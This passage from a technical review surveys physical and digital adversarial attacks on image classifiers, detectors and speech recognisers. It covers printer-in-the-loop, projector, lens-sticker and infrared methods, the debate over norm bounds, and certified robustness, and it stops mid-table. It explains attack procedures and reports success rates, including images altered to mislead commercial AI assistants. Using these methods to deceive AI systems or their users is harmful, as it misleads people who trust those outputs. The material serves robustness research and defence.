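where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph's pixel values, and D is a table of how much each photographed value changes when each value in the file changes. The attacker can compute g from the photograph and the model. D is the difficulty, because nobody has a formula for an office printer and a phone. Measuring it directly would take about one print for each of the 270,000 values in a 300 by 300 colour image.

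Xu and colleagues left D out. They wrote the photograph as

d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + C

where C is the difference between the photograph and the file, and treated C as a constant when computing the gradient. C isn't really constant, because a different file would come out of the printer with different errors. But the attack gets a fresh value of C from every new photograph, so the mistake doesn't build up. With C constant, the gradient is simply g. If brightening a spot in the photograph would raise the loss, the attack brightens the same spot in the file.

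This trick is known as a straight-through estimator, and researchers had already used it to break digital defences that pass images through filters with no usable gradient. With projected gradient descent, each round goes like this:

1. Print x + δ, photograph the sheet, and crop out the picture.
2. Run the classifier on the photograph and compute g.
3. Move every value in the file by 1/255 in the direction given by the sign of g, and clip any value that has left the norm ball.

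The shortcut works best if the printer and camera handle each spot separately and a lighter spot in the file always gives a lighter spot in the photograph. D then has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Leaving D out changes the size of each entry of the gradient but not its sign, and the standard L-infinity attacks use only the sign. An L2 attack also uses the relative sizes, so it would lose some accuracy.

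Xu and colleagues write that the sign is "always accurate", which is too strong because lens blur and resampling both mix neighbouring spots. The table uses the four-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights (4, −1, 1, −2) and an error threshold of 3ε. It gives the true gradient when each photographed value is a blend of its own spot in the file and the spots on either side.

| Blend | True gradient | Effect of the straight-through pattern, ε(1, −1, 1, −1) | Best possible effect |
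|---|---|---|---|
| 80% own spot, 10% from each neighbour | (3.1, −0.3, 0.5, −1.5) | +5.4ε | +5.4ε |
| 60% own spot, 20% from each neighbour | (2.2, 0.4, 0, −1.0) | +2.8ε | +3.6ε |

Every sign is correct under light blur, but heavier blur flips the second one. The attack then falls just short of the threshold, even though a different pattern within the same bound would have crossed it. A badly aligned crop has a similar effect.

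The four-pixel example can't show why the photographs help, because a linear classifier has the same gradient at the file as at the photograph. In a deep network the gradient changes from one image to the next. An attack that works only from files therefore uses gradients computed at images the classifier will never receive, and their directions get further from the right ones with every step.

### Six images on paper

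Xu and colleagues followed the set-up of the original printing experiment. They picked six ImageNet photographs of different kinds of object at random and attacked a ResNet-50 classifier. The iterative attack took 12 steps from a random starting point. They printed the images on an office colour laser printer, using 113 sheets in total, and photographed each sheet by hand with an iPhone 13 Pro.

ResNet-50 classified five of the six unaltered images correctly, both as files and as photographs. The table shows how many it got right after each attack.

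| Attack | Bound | Ordinary attack, as files | Ordinary attack, photographed | Printer in the loop, as files | Printer in the loop, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2/255 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast gradient sign | 4/255 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast gradient sign | 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast gradient sign | 16/255 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
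| Projected gradient descent | 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At 4/255, the usual ImageNet bound, the ordinary iterative attack fooled the classifier on every digital file, but the classifier labelled half of the images correctly once they were printed. When the attack's iterations included printing, it labelled none of the printed images correctly. Including printing also improved the single-step method, which needs only one photograph of the clean print to compute the perturbation.

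The perturbations tuned for paper worked much less well as digital files. With projected gradient descent at 2/255, ResNet-50 classified five of the six files correctly, the same number as without an attack. This is because the attack raised the loss at x + δ + C, where C includes the printer's colour errors and the camera's processing. Without printing, C disappears and the classifier receives x + δ, an image the attack never tested. So the attack now relies on the printer's errors rather than just having to overcome them.

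The physical attack was still weaker than a digital one. On digital files, projected gradient descent needed at most two steps to make the classifier wrong on every image, and it pushed the loss far higher than the physical attack did. The physical attack at 16/255 needed five steps to get every image wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that it was weaker not only because of the imperfect cropping but also because paper limits the range of colours the attacker can reach.

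### How much the paper result shows

Six images are a very small sample. If the classifier's true accuracy under this attack were 39%, it would still get all six wrong about one time in twenty. Because it misclassified one image without any attack, the perturbations changed only five answers. With five images, the same calculation gives 45%.

The advantage over the ordinary attack is not certain either. At 4/255 the two methods gave different results on three images, and the new one did better on all three. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The new method also did better in seven of the eight rows above and tied in the other, which is some further evidence, but the rows all use the same six images, so they are far from independent.

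The conditions also suited the attacker. Someone held the phone roughly straight above each flat sheet and photographed it only once, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same sheet would work again. The attacker also needed full access to the model and had to photograph a dozen successive prints under conditions like those of the final attack. This may be realistic for a photo app that anyone can install, if the model's weights are public, but it is much harder for a camera on a passing car.

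The bound of 4/255 applies to the file sent to the printer, not to the pixels the camera recorded. Sensor noise alone exceeds that bound at some pixels, so a photograph of the altered sheet was almost certainly more than 4/255 away from a photograph of the clean one. The experiment therefore reproduced the error without preserving the perturbation. A bound on the file is still meaningful because it limits how different the two sheets look to a person, which was the norm's original purpose.

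### A bounded poster in a simulated street

Xu and colleagues ran a second test in the driving simulator CARLA. They recreated 20 street scenes, each with a picture of city art on a rectangular panel. The attack could change only that picture, within a small L-infinity bound. It targeted a Faster R-CNN detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians.

When a panel is seen at an angle, the pixels in the file and in the camera image don't correspond one to one, so the identity shortcut fails. The team replaced it with a simple renderer that only stretches the picture into the right position. The simulator's own engine, with full lighting, produced the image for the detector, and the simple renderer was used only to carry the gradient back to the right places on the panel.

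They measured the result as AP50, the average precision when a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Picture on the panel | AP50 |
|---|---|
| No panel picture at all | 44.81% |
| Unaltered city art | 43.29% |
| Art changed by up to 2/255 | 33.20% |
| Art changed by up to 4/255 | 17.12% |
| Art changed by up to 8/255 | 4.22% |
| Unbounded change, simulator in the loop | 0.00% |
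| Unbounded change, simulator not in the loop | 38.73% |

In the last row, a panel with no bound on its colours was computed without the simulator. It did less damage than a panel that the attack could change by only 2/255 but tested in the simulator at every step. For this detector, accurate rendering mattered more than the size of the change.

A score of 4.22% doesn't mean that the detector missed nearly all the cars, because AP50 also falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there. At 8/255, the attack raised the number of false detections on empty background from 15 to 110. The number of missed objects, already 306 before the attack, rose to 436.

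The bounded attacks used 200 rounds of optimisation on still scenes in a simulator, which adds no errors from printing or a hand-held camera and can redraw the scene any number of times. To do the same in a real street, an attacker would need either 200 posters or an electronic display, and a camera placed where the victim's would be. The original artwork would also have to be there already, because the bound limits only the changes made to it.

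### Larger tests since 2024

Researchers don't seem to have repeated the paper experiment on more images, or to have combined it with expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging over views that made the turtle work. Xu and colleagues left that to future work. Adding EOT looks practical, because the attacker could photograph each print from several positions and average the gradients without printing more. It's unclear whether 4/255 would still be enough, since a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

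The ballot experiment of March 2026 was much larger and did not need a printer in the loop. Kamal and colleagues tested 1,000 printed bubbles per attack, half blank and half filled. A model that reads every bubble as filled gets 50% of them right, so an accuracy close to 50% suggests the attack worked on nearly all the blank ones. The table shows accuracy after printing and scanning at the bounds the expert panel chose.

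| Model | Clean bubbles | L2 bound of 2 | L-infinity bound of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

Small bounded perturbations survived a real printer and scanner almost intact on two of the four models. Judged by the numbers alone, this is the best evidence so far. It makes sense that ordinary attacks are enough for the support vector machine, because it is linear and its gradient is therefore the same for the file and the scan. That explanation doesn't apply to CaiT, which is a large transformer. A scanned ballot is about as easy as a physical test can be, because the images are tiny, there are only two possible labels and the viewpoint doesn't change.

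In January 2025, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested an attack that projected a patch onto an object, photographed it, used the photograph to update the patch, and projected it again. It compared this patch with one computed digitally and printed on a $35,000 professional machine. With the printed patch, the detector YOLOv3 still found a stop sign with a confidence of 1.00 and a model car with 0.96. With the projected patch, its confidence was 0 for the stop sign and 0.16 for the car. Outdoors, confidence for a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39, and a parked car initially detected at 0.95 was no longer detected.

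This supports the idea that testing an attack in the physical world while optimising it makes it much more effective, but the perturbations were not bounded. The largest change to any value in the image averaged 219/255 for the projected patches and 49/255 for the printed ones, so some of the advantage may come from brightness. The projector's light also spilled onto the surroundings, which raised the L2 distance.

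### Projected light

A projector can change a scene almost as freely as paint can, without touching it. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, came closest to producing a norm-bounded perturbation in the strict sense, because they set the bound on the predicted camera picture itself. Their model of a single pixel is

camera colour = V · M(f) + b

where f is the colour sent to the projector, M is the projector's brightness curve, V is a 3 by 3 table of how the surface and the camera mix the three colours, and b is the background light. They estimated all of this from six calibration photographs. The attack then looked for a change to the camera picture that fooled the classifier, stayed within the norm bound, and was one the projector could actually cause.

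The last condition rules out many perturbations. A projector can't remove light that is already there, so the team started from an even grey illumination and made each spot brighter or darker. Suppose full projector brightness raises a certain pixel by only 5% of its range, because the surface is dark in that colour. With the grey level at 140/255, and assuming a straight-line brightness curve for simplicity, the projector can then raise the pixel by about 6/255 or lower it by about 7/255, so a perturbation of 8/255 is impossible there. Shiny surfaces and colours that already saturate the camera, such as the red of a bright shirt, are also hard to attack.

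The team ran 64 attacks, each aiming for a particular wrong label on one of four real objects. In half of them the L-infinity bound was 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255, and the other half used an L2 bound. Altogether 31 succeeded, including 15 of the 32 with the L-infinity bound. The object mattered far more than the norm:

| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 of 16 |
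| Basketball | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 3 of 16 |

These attacks did succeed with bounded changes, and their task was harder than in the paper experiment, where any wrong label counted. Two details make them a weaker test of the usual threat model. The bound applies to the predicted picture, while the real photograph also contains the model's prediction errors and sensor noise. The change is also measured from the scene under grey projector light, so the bound doesn't count the effect of switching the projector on, which a passer-by would notice.

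Gnanasambandam and colleagues say their attack cannot go unnoticed, because the light has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the projector and on the surface. They also gave each block of 8 by 8 pixels the same gradient, which makes the pattern coarse and probably easier to see than a fine one of the same norm. The attack on a metal stop sign survived a 30-degree shift of the camera but failed when the camera zoomed out too far.

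Huang and Ling (2020) had pursued the same goal differently in *SPAA*, by training a neural network to predict what the camera records for any projected pattern and then optimising the pattern through that network. They point out that an attacker can't just compute a digital perturbation and work backwards to the pattern to project, because the perturbation may require light in a shadow or more brightness than the projector can produce.

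The method alternates between strengthening the error when the attack is too weak and making the pattern less visible when the attack is strong enough. An attack counts as strong enough only if the perturbation also reaches a minimum size. A norm bound limits how large the perturbation can be, but an attack that has to pass through a real camera also needs this minimum, or noise and small prediction errors will undo it.

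A follow-up, *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also set a minimum for the change, but measured it as colour difference on the CIEDE2000 scale instead of with a norm. It strengthened the attack whenever the difference fell below a threshold of 2 to 5. A difference of about 1 is barely visible, so these patterns are faint but visible. The attack combined gradients from three classifiers and concentrated the light on the parts of the object that mattered most to the classifiers. According to the paper, earlier projector attacks could lose much of their effect if the camera moved even slightly. *CAPAA* was tested from seven camera settings, with turns of up to 30 degrees and small changes of focal length, and the paper reports higher success rates and less visible patterns than earlier methods.

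### Stickers on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can put the perturbation on the lens instead of in the scene. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed a few coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the lens. The same dots affect every picture the camera takes.

A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a large translucent smudge. At each pixel the result is

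new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × dot colour

where α, the opacity, is highest in the middle of the smudge and fades towards its edge. Printing a smaller dot doesn't give a smaller smudge, only a more transparent one of the same size. Fine patterns of the kind that digital attacks produce are therefore out of reach. Six dots give the attacker 12 position numbers and six choices from a list of ten printable colours, compared with 150,528 separate values in a digital attack.

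The team did not impose a norm bound. They printed dots that they considered inconspicuous, fitted the formula to photographs taken through them, and let the attack choose only the dots' positions and colours. The resulting smudges easily exceed the usual bounds. A dot with a peak opacity of 30%, which the team used as an illustration, lowers a colour channel from 230 to 161 if the dot contains none of that colour, a change of 69/255. The opacity would have to be below about 3.5% to keep the change at that pixel within 8/255.

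They filmed five short videos of 1,000 frames each, moving the camera around a keyboard, a street sign or a mug. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's label in 43% to 61% of the frames, depending on the video. On average, it gave the attacker's label in 52% of frames and the correct label in 27%. Most of the errors were therefore the label the attacker had chosen, which random smudges would rarely cause. The same kind of attack did worse on image files. With six dots, ResNet-50 classified 36% of ImageNet keyboards as computer mice, compared with 55% of the frames in the keyboard video, probably because the video shows only one keyboard and the test set shows many.

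A device inside the camera's optics could in principle produce much finer patterns. *Light Lies* (2021) proposes taking over the computer that controls a spatial light modulator, a component that alters light point by point on its way to the sensor. In a simulation, the attacked system produced pictures of similar quality that fooled the classifier, but ordinary cameras don't contain this component.

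### Infrared light that people can't see

Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used this to attack traffic signs with less than $50 of equipment. They printed dark squares on a transparent film and shone an infrared torch through it at the sign. The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter, which the team says is common in modern cars because filters cost money and make night vision worse.

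The range of patterns is narrow. Most of the tests used a grid of about 16 by 16 squares, each either lit or unlit. The light adds mainly to the red channel and can't darken anything or produce a chosen colour. Because on-or-off choices give no useful gradient, the attack tries random arrangements and keeps any that improve the result. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its weights, and it uses EOT to cope with changes in angle, distance, brightness and alignment.

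Zimmer and colleagues set no norm bound and had little reason to, because a small norm is meant to keep people from noticing a change, and people can't see this one at all, however large it is in the camera's picture. The light adds a multiple of each pixel's red value, so even a factor of 0.1 raises a red value of 100 by 10/255, which exceeds the common bound of 8/255.

Sunlight is the main limit on the attack. In digital simulations on German signs, the attack caused speed limits to be misread as the lowest limit in 92.5% of images at 2,000 lux, 41% at 4,000 lux and under 5% at 5,000 lux. Full daylight is often well above 10,000 lux. On real signs, reported success rates were up to 100% under various lighting conditions, distances and angles, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h.

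### Sound

Research on speech recognition followed a similar sequence, somewhat faster. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered speech recordings so that the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed them as any sentence they chose. They limited the peak loudness of the added sound relative to that of the recording, which is effectively an L-infinity bound. The attack worked on sound files but failed when a loudspeaker played the recordings to a microphone. Later that year, Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma included simulated echoes, noise and the frequency limits of loudspeakers and microphones in the optimisation, much as EOT does for images, and their recordings worked over the air. In 2019, Yao Qin, Carlini and colleagues replaced the loudness limit with a model of human hearing, which they used to hide the added sound behind louder sounds at nearby frequencies.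 They also built versions to withstand echoes, but tested those only in simulated rooms.

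## Do norm bounds describe what real attackers can do?

A bounded perturbation can sometimes survive a printer and a camera, as the ballot and paper experiments found, but that doesn't show that a real attacker would keep to the bound. Many papers had proposed defences against norm-bounded attacks and justified them on grounds of security. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker would want to fool and could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and reported that they were "unable to find a compelling example".

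They classified attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirate stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, which has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to people | A disguised person who is banned from a building and has to pass both cameras and guards |
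| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual norm-bounded attack is closest to the first row, the only row without an example. In the boxing case, the viewers are on the pirate's side, so they will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. A spammer or a person in disguise doesn't start from a given input, so there is no original to measure a perturbation from.

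Gilmer and colleagues accept that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, which is easier to deny and may work for longer. But an attacker who fails with a faint change can usually try an obvious one, so a defence that stops only faint changes may not stop the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, not full analyses of any system, and their failure to find an attacker who must keep changes faint doesn't prove that none exists. The two strongest candidates since then both involve digital files.

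### A stop sign

Papers on defences often used the stop sign to explain why small perturbations were dangerous. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to run through a junction could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this requires any knowledge of machine learning, and a sign lying on the ground goes undetected at every distance and angle and in any light.

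Stickers take more effort because the attacker has to optimise them against a model, and they still fail in some frames. A faint pattern within a norm bound takes at least as much work and is even less reliable.

Signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors sometimes miss intact ones. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with a missing stop sign even when nobody is attacking it, and this ability partly protects it against attacks that hide the sign. It also has to cope with signs that aren't real, since people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

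The comparison slightly favours the simple attack, though. A missing sign endangers every driver, and someone will probably report it, while a sign that only cars misread could stay up for months. A roadside attacker therefore has good reason to be discreet, but doesn't need a small-norm perturbation, because stickers that look like graffiti are discreet enough.

Gilmer and colleagues reason similarly about other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person can review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph stops the person from reading it too. An impostor at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses, since the mask might fool the guard as well as the camera.

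### An uploaded image

Someone who uploads a picture controls every value in the file. The perturbation does not have to pass through a printer, scene or lens, so physical realisability does not matter, and the uploader can use any perturbation in the norm ball. This leaves open whether the uploader has any reason to stay inside it.

Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter usually has no such reason, because the picture only has to remain recognisable. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services with about 600,000 queries. They used seven simple image edits that required neither gradients nor knowledge of the services' models. For each service, they took pictures it had flagged as unsafe and counted how many it passed after an edit. The simple attack that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018 still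 worked some of the time on all three services, although the success rates varied widely between services and edits.

Other uploaders do need to go unnoticed. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answered Gilmer and colleagues directly with the case of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network that wants to get past such a blocker fits the standard assumptions closely:

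- The classifier runs in the user's browser, so the network can download it and study it in full.
- The network has to show a particular advertisement and can't keep trying new ones until one gets through.
- The user shouldn't notice that anything has changed.

The team attacked seven ad detectors with a 100% success rate. Some blockers classify a screenshot of the whole page, most of which the attacker doesn't control. For these, the team borrowed methods from physical attacks to make the perturbation work whatever else appeared on the page. This case fits norm bounds better than anything in the 2018 search, although a faintly visible texture might serve the ad network almost as well as an invisible one.

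AI assistants provide a stronger case, because people now ask them what a picture shows and often believe the answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts a picture that looks ordinary to people but that an assistant misidentifies. The assistant honestly reports what it has detected, and the user has no reason to doubt it. A visible pattern would warn the user, so this attack depends on the change being hard to see.

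Researchers used projected gradient descent on publicly available models to alter images within an L-infinity bound of 8/255, then showed the images to commercial assistants whose weights they didn't have. One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, altered to make the assistants judge them fake. Six models did so in 37.5% to 100% of trials on average, depending on the model. In another test, with 90 altered portraits of public figures, four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%.

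Zhang and colleagues concede that adversarial examples had until then "mostly remained a theoretical curiosity", and that in practice simpler methods such as stickers often achieve the same goals. They also didn't keep to one norm bound in their own attack, but raised it to 32/255 for pictures with prominent text, which were harder to attack. This attacker is limited by whether the user notices the change, and the norm is only an estimate of that.

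### Closeness in a norm and looking alike

Norm bounds are a poor estimate of what real attackers can do, even for ordinary changes. If a picture gets 10% brighter, a pixel value of 200 becomes 220. That change of 20/255 is two and a half times the common CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 and five times the ImageNet bound of 4/255. Every value above 80 changes by more than 8/255. For a uniform mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 norm of the change is about 388 × 12.8/255, or 19.5. Brightening that picture by just 1.6% exceeds an L2 bound of 3.

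Now take a picture of the same size that is black on the left and white on the right, and move the edge sideways by one pixel. One column of 224 pixels changes from black to white, or the reverse. Each pixel has three values, so

‖δ‖₂ = √(224 × 3 × 1²) = √672 ≈ 26

and the L-infinity norm is 255/255, the largest possible. Moving only four pixels of the edge would give √12, or about 3.5, which is still over an L2 bound of 3. A camera that records 224 pixels across a 60-degree view would cause the full shift by turning about 0.3 degrees.

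*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) concludes that closeness in an Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to look like the original to a person. In other words, some images outside the norm ball look like the original, and some images inside it don't.

The brightened picture and the shifted edge are already evidence that a small norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues cite two thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels that another team had slightly rotated and shifted. People could still easily recognise a dog and a horse, but a network labelled them a cat and a truck. The changes had L2 norms of at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43, and L-infinity norms of at least 222/255.

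To test sufficiency, they recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. Each person saw only one of three versions: unaltered images, images altered to fool a network but not people, or images altered to fool both. The changes in the two altered versions were about the same size. For the L2 and L-infinity tests, the team raised SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, in the version meant to fool only the network and lowered it in the version meant to fool both. For the L0 test, which limits the number of changed pixels, a team member edited the digits by hand to fool people.

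| Images and limit | Human accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of about 26/255 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, and people who saw the edited digits were almost as confident in their answers as those who saw the originals. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear because participants were much less sure of their answers. Some may have found the pictures hard to make out instead of seeing a different object.

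The CIFAR-10 limits were also generous. An L-infinity norm of 26/255 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 norm of 6, spread evenly, allows a change of about 28/255 per value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might not fool people. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder version of the problem at 8/255. The team attacked CIFAR-10 images to fool their best model, which still labelled 74% of them correctly. They then showed people the images the model got wrong. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer matched their original labels, so people would score about 90%.

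Both studies attacked adversarially trained networks, which are harder to fool with changes that mean nothing to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on these networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. The results therefore don't show that the usual perturbations computed against ordinary networks change what people think a picture shows.

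Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity is difficult. Sharif and colleagues found that the similarity measure SSIM scored two pictures of different animals at 0.89 out of 1, but scored one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself at only 0.77. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed measuring distance with a neural network trained to approximate human judgements. Most norm-bounded changes and small shifts count as close by this measure, while conspicuous patches don't. Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that the best available measures of similarity were themselves neural networks, the kind of system whose reliability was in question.

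### Norm bounds as a research tool

Much of the case for norm bounds doesn't depend on whether they describe real attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, norm-bounded examples were intended as a toy problem in the 2014 paper that made them popular. The problem would be easy to evaluate, and solving it might help with harder ones. A norm bound lets different teams test their models on exactly the same task.

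Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that researchers lost the advantage of a clearly defined attack when they moved from image classifiers to large language models. With an image classifier and an L-infinity bound of 8/255, everyone knows which inputs the attacker may use and can count the errors, and gradients find strong attacks automatically. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse, have no comparable limit. Harmful answers also have no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues also report that people still found better attacks by hand than automated methods did.

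Rando and colleagues also present the opposite view, that norm bounds were always a simplified stand-in and that researchers who have dropped them are finally working on real security problems, which are bound to be messier. They reply that even the simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for a vaguer problem if researchers can't make progress on a carefully defined one. They ask researchers to state in each paper whether the work aims to improve security or scientific understanding, much as Gilmer and colleagues had asked seven years earlier.

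Even if the norm bound is exact, robustness scores are less so, because a test measures only the worst perturbation that a particular attack found, and a better attack may find a worse one. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that had proved weaker than their inventors reported.

Rando and colleagues call resistance to norm-bounded changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. This is right for a model meant to withstand every harmless change, provided the bound is small enough that the correct label stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate suggests that 8/255 is slightly too large for some CIFAR-10 images. But a model can resist a particular attacker without resisting all norm-bounded changes. Someone who can only put stickers on a sign can't exploit a classifier's failure on a faint pattern, because they can't produce that pattern.

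The failure is still a defect in the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, presents the comparison with people as reason enough to study such failures. Even on tasks where a model outperforms people, small perturbations can often reduce it to random guessing, which suggests that it reaches its answers very differently from people. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that such errors are worth removing, but objected to describing this work as security without naming a system it would make more secure.

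"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) points out that a defence against small perturbations can make a system easier to attack in other ways. In the paper's "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on how much weight to give this, and the paper includes his dissent. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models, as well as how common errors are. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can reliably find errors among them. Goodfellow suggested estimating how often attackers will be present and choosing the model accordingly.

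Suppose a defence costs a percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones, and a share p of inputs come from attackers. The defence is worthwhile if

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a ÷ (a + b)

In one comparison that Goodfellow used, the defended model was better only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This implies that it gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost on ordinary images. But every attack in that comparison was a ten-step attack within an L-infinity bound. If some attackers instead made visible changes that the defence didn't stop, the average gain under attack would be smaller and the threshold higher. The value of the defence therefore depends on how many real attackers would keep to the bound.

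The same question arises for certified robustness, a proof, sometimes statistical, that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the model's output on a given input. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept that a larger certified bound generally makes an attack harder to carry out and easier to detect, but say this does not hold for rotations and shifts, which can be easy to make and hard to notice even when their norm is large.

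A guarantee in one norm may also mean little in another. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a certified L2 bound of 3 protects against all L-infinity perturbations only up to about 2/255. Attackers don't have to respect either limit. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear the word "guarantee" may get "security theater".

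## Does robustness to norm-bounded attacks protect against physical ones?

Training a model to resist faint, norm-bounded changes could also help it resist physical attacks that ignore the bound, such as stickers and patterned clothes. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and experiments have given mixed results.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of radius ε for a recorded image x covers any change of at most ε in the recorded pixels, whether it comes from paint, light, a smudge on the lens or an edit to the file. If the change is larger, the certificate doesn't apply, and the model may be right or wrong.

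In a two-dimensional picture, x is a dot and the norm ball is a small circle around it. Every image the camera could record after a change the attacker can make to the scene lies in a long, narrow band that passes through the dot and runs far beyond the circle on both sides.

| Where the model makes an error | Does it lower the norm-based score? | Can the physical attacker cause it? |
|---|---|---|
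| In the circle but off the band | Yes | No |
| In the circle and on the band | Yes | Yes |
| On the band but outside the circle | No | Yes |

Most of the band therefore remains untested even when the score is high, and a low score may come entirely from images that no physical change would produce.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) treats a threat model as the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of each original. The risk is the average of the worst loss in that set, which adversarial training tries to minimise. The worst loss in a subset can't exceed the worst loss in the full set, so if every input available to a physical attacker lay within the norm bound, that attacker could do no more damage than a norm-bounded one. The paper deals with the opposite case, in which the attacker's set contains everything the defender trained on and more. Most physical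 attackers fit neither case, because their sets include some inputs outside the norm bound but not all the inputs within it.

The four-pixel example shows how misleading a norm-based score can be. The classifier from earlier has weights (4, −1, 1, −2) and makes a mistake if its total rises by more than 3ε. A second classifier has the same threshold but weights (½, ½, ½, ½). An L-infinity change of size c can raise the first classifier's total by up to 8c, but the second's by only 2c.

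| Largest change that can't cause a mistake | Weights (4, −1, 1, −2) | Weights (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, L-infinity norm | 0.375ε | 1.5ε |
| Lamp that brightens all four pixels equally | 1.5ε | 1.5ε |
| Shading that brightens the left half and darkens the right | 0.75ε | No limit |

How much norm robustness helps against a physical attack depends on what the attacker can change. The new classifier would pass a test with a bound of ε that the original would fail. It is also safer against the shading, but both classifiers make a mistake at exactly the same lamp brightness.

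Sensor noise in a real camera also uses up some of the radius. If two photographs of an unchanged scene typically differ by 1/255 per value, the L2 distance between them is 388/255, or about 1.5, for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any given pattern, so the squared L2 sizes of the noise and the physical change add, and a certified L2 radius of 3 leaves room for a physical change of about √(3² − 1.5²), or 2.6. Noise is a bigger problem for an L-infinity certificate, because the noise in a single pixel can exceed the whole radius.

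### Norm-trained classifiers against stickers and glasses

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik tested how well two standard defences work against physical attacks. The first was adversarial training with L-infinity bounds from 4/255 to 32/255. The second was randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each, returns the most common answer, and gives a statistical certificate of robustness in the L2 norm.

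They simulated the attacks on image files, changing only the pixels under the eyeglass frames or the stickers. The attacker knew the whole model and didn't have to account for printing or changing views. This made the attacks stronger than real ones, so a real attacker would probably lower accuracy less than the table below shows. The table covers 40 pictures of stop signs, attacked for 1,000 steps with stickers shaped like those of Eykholt and colleagues.

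| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
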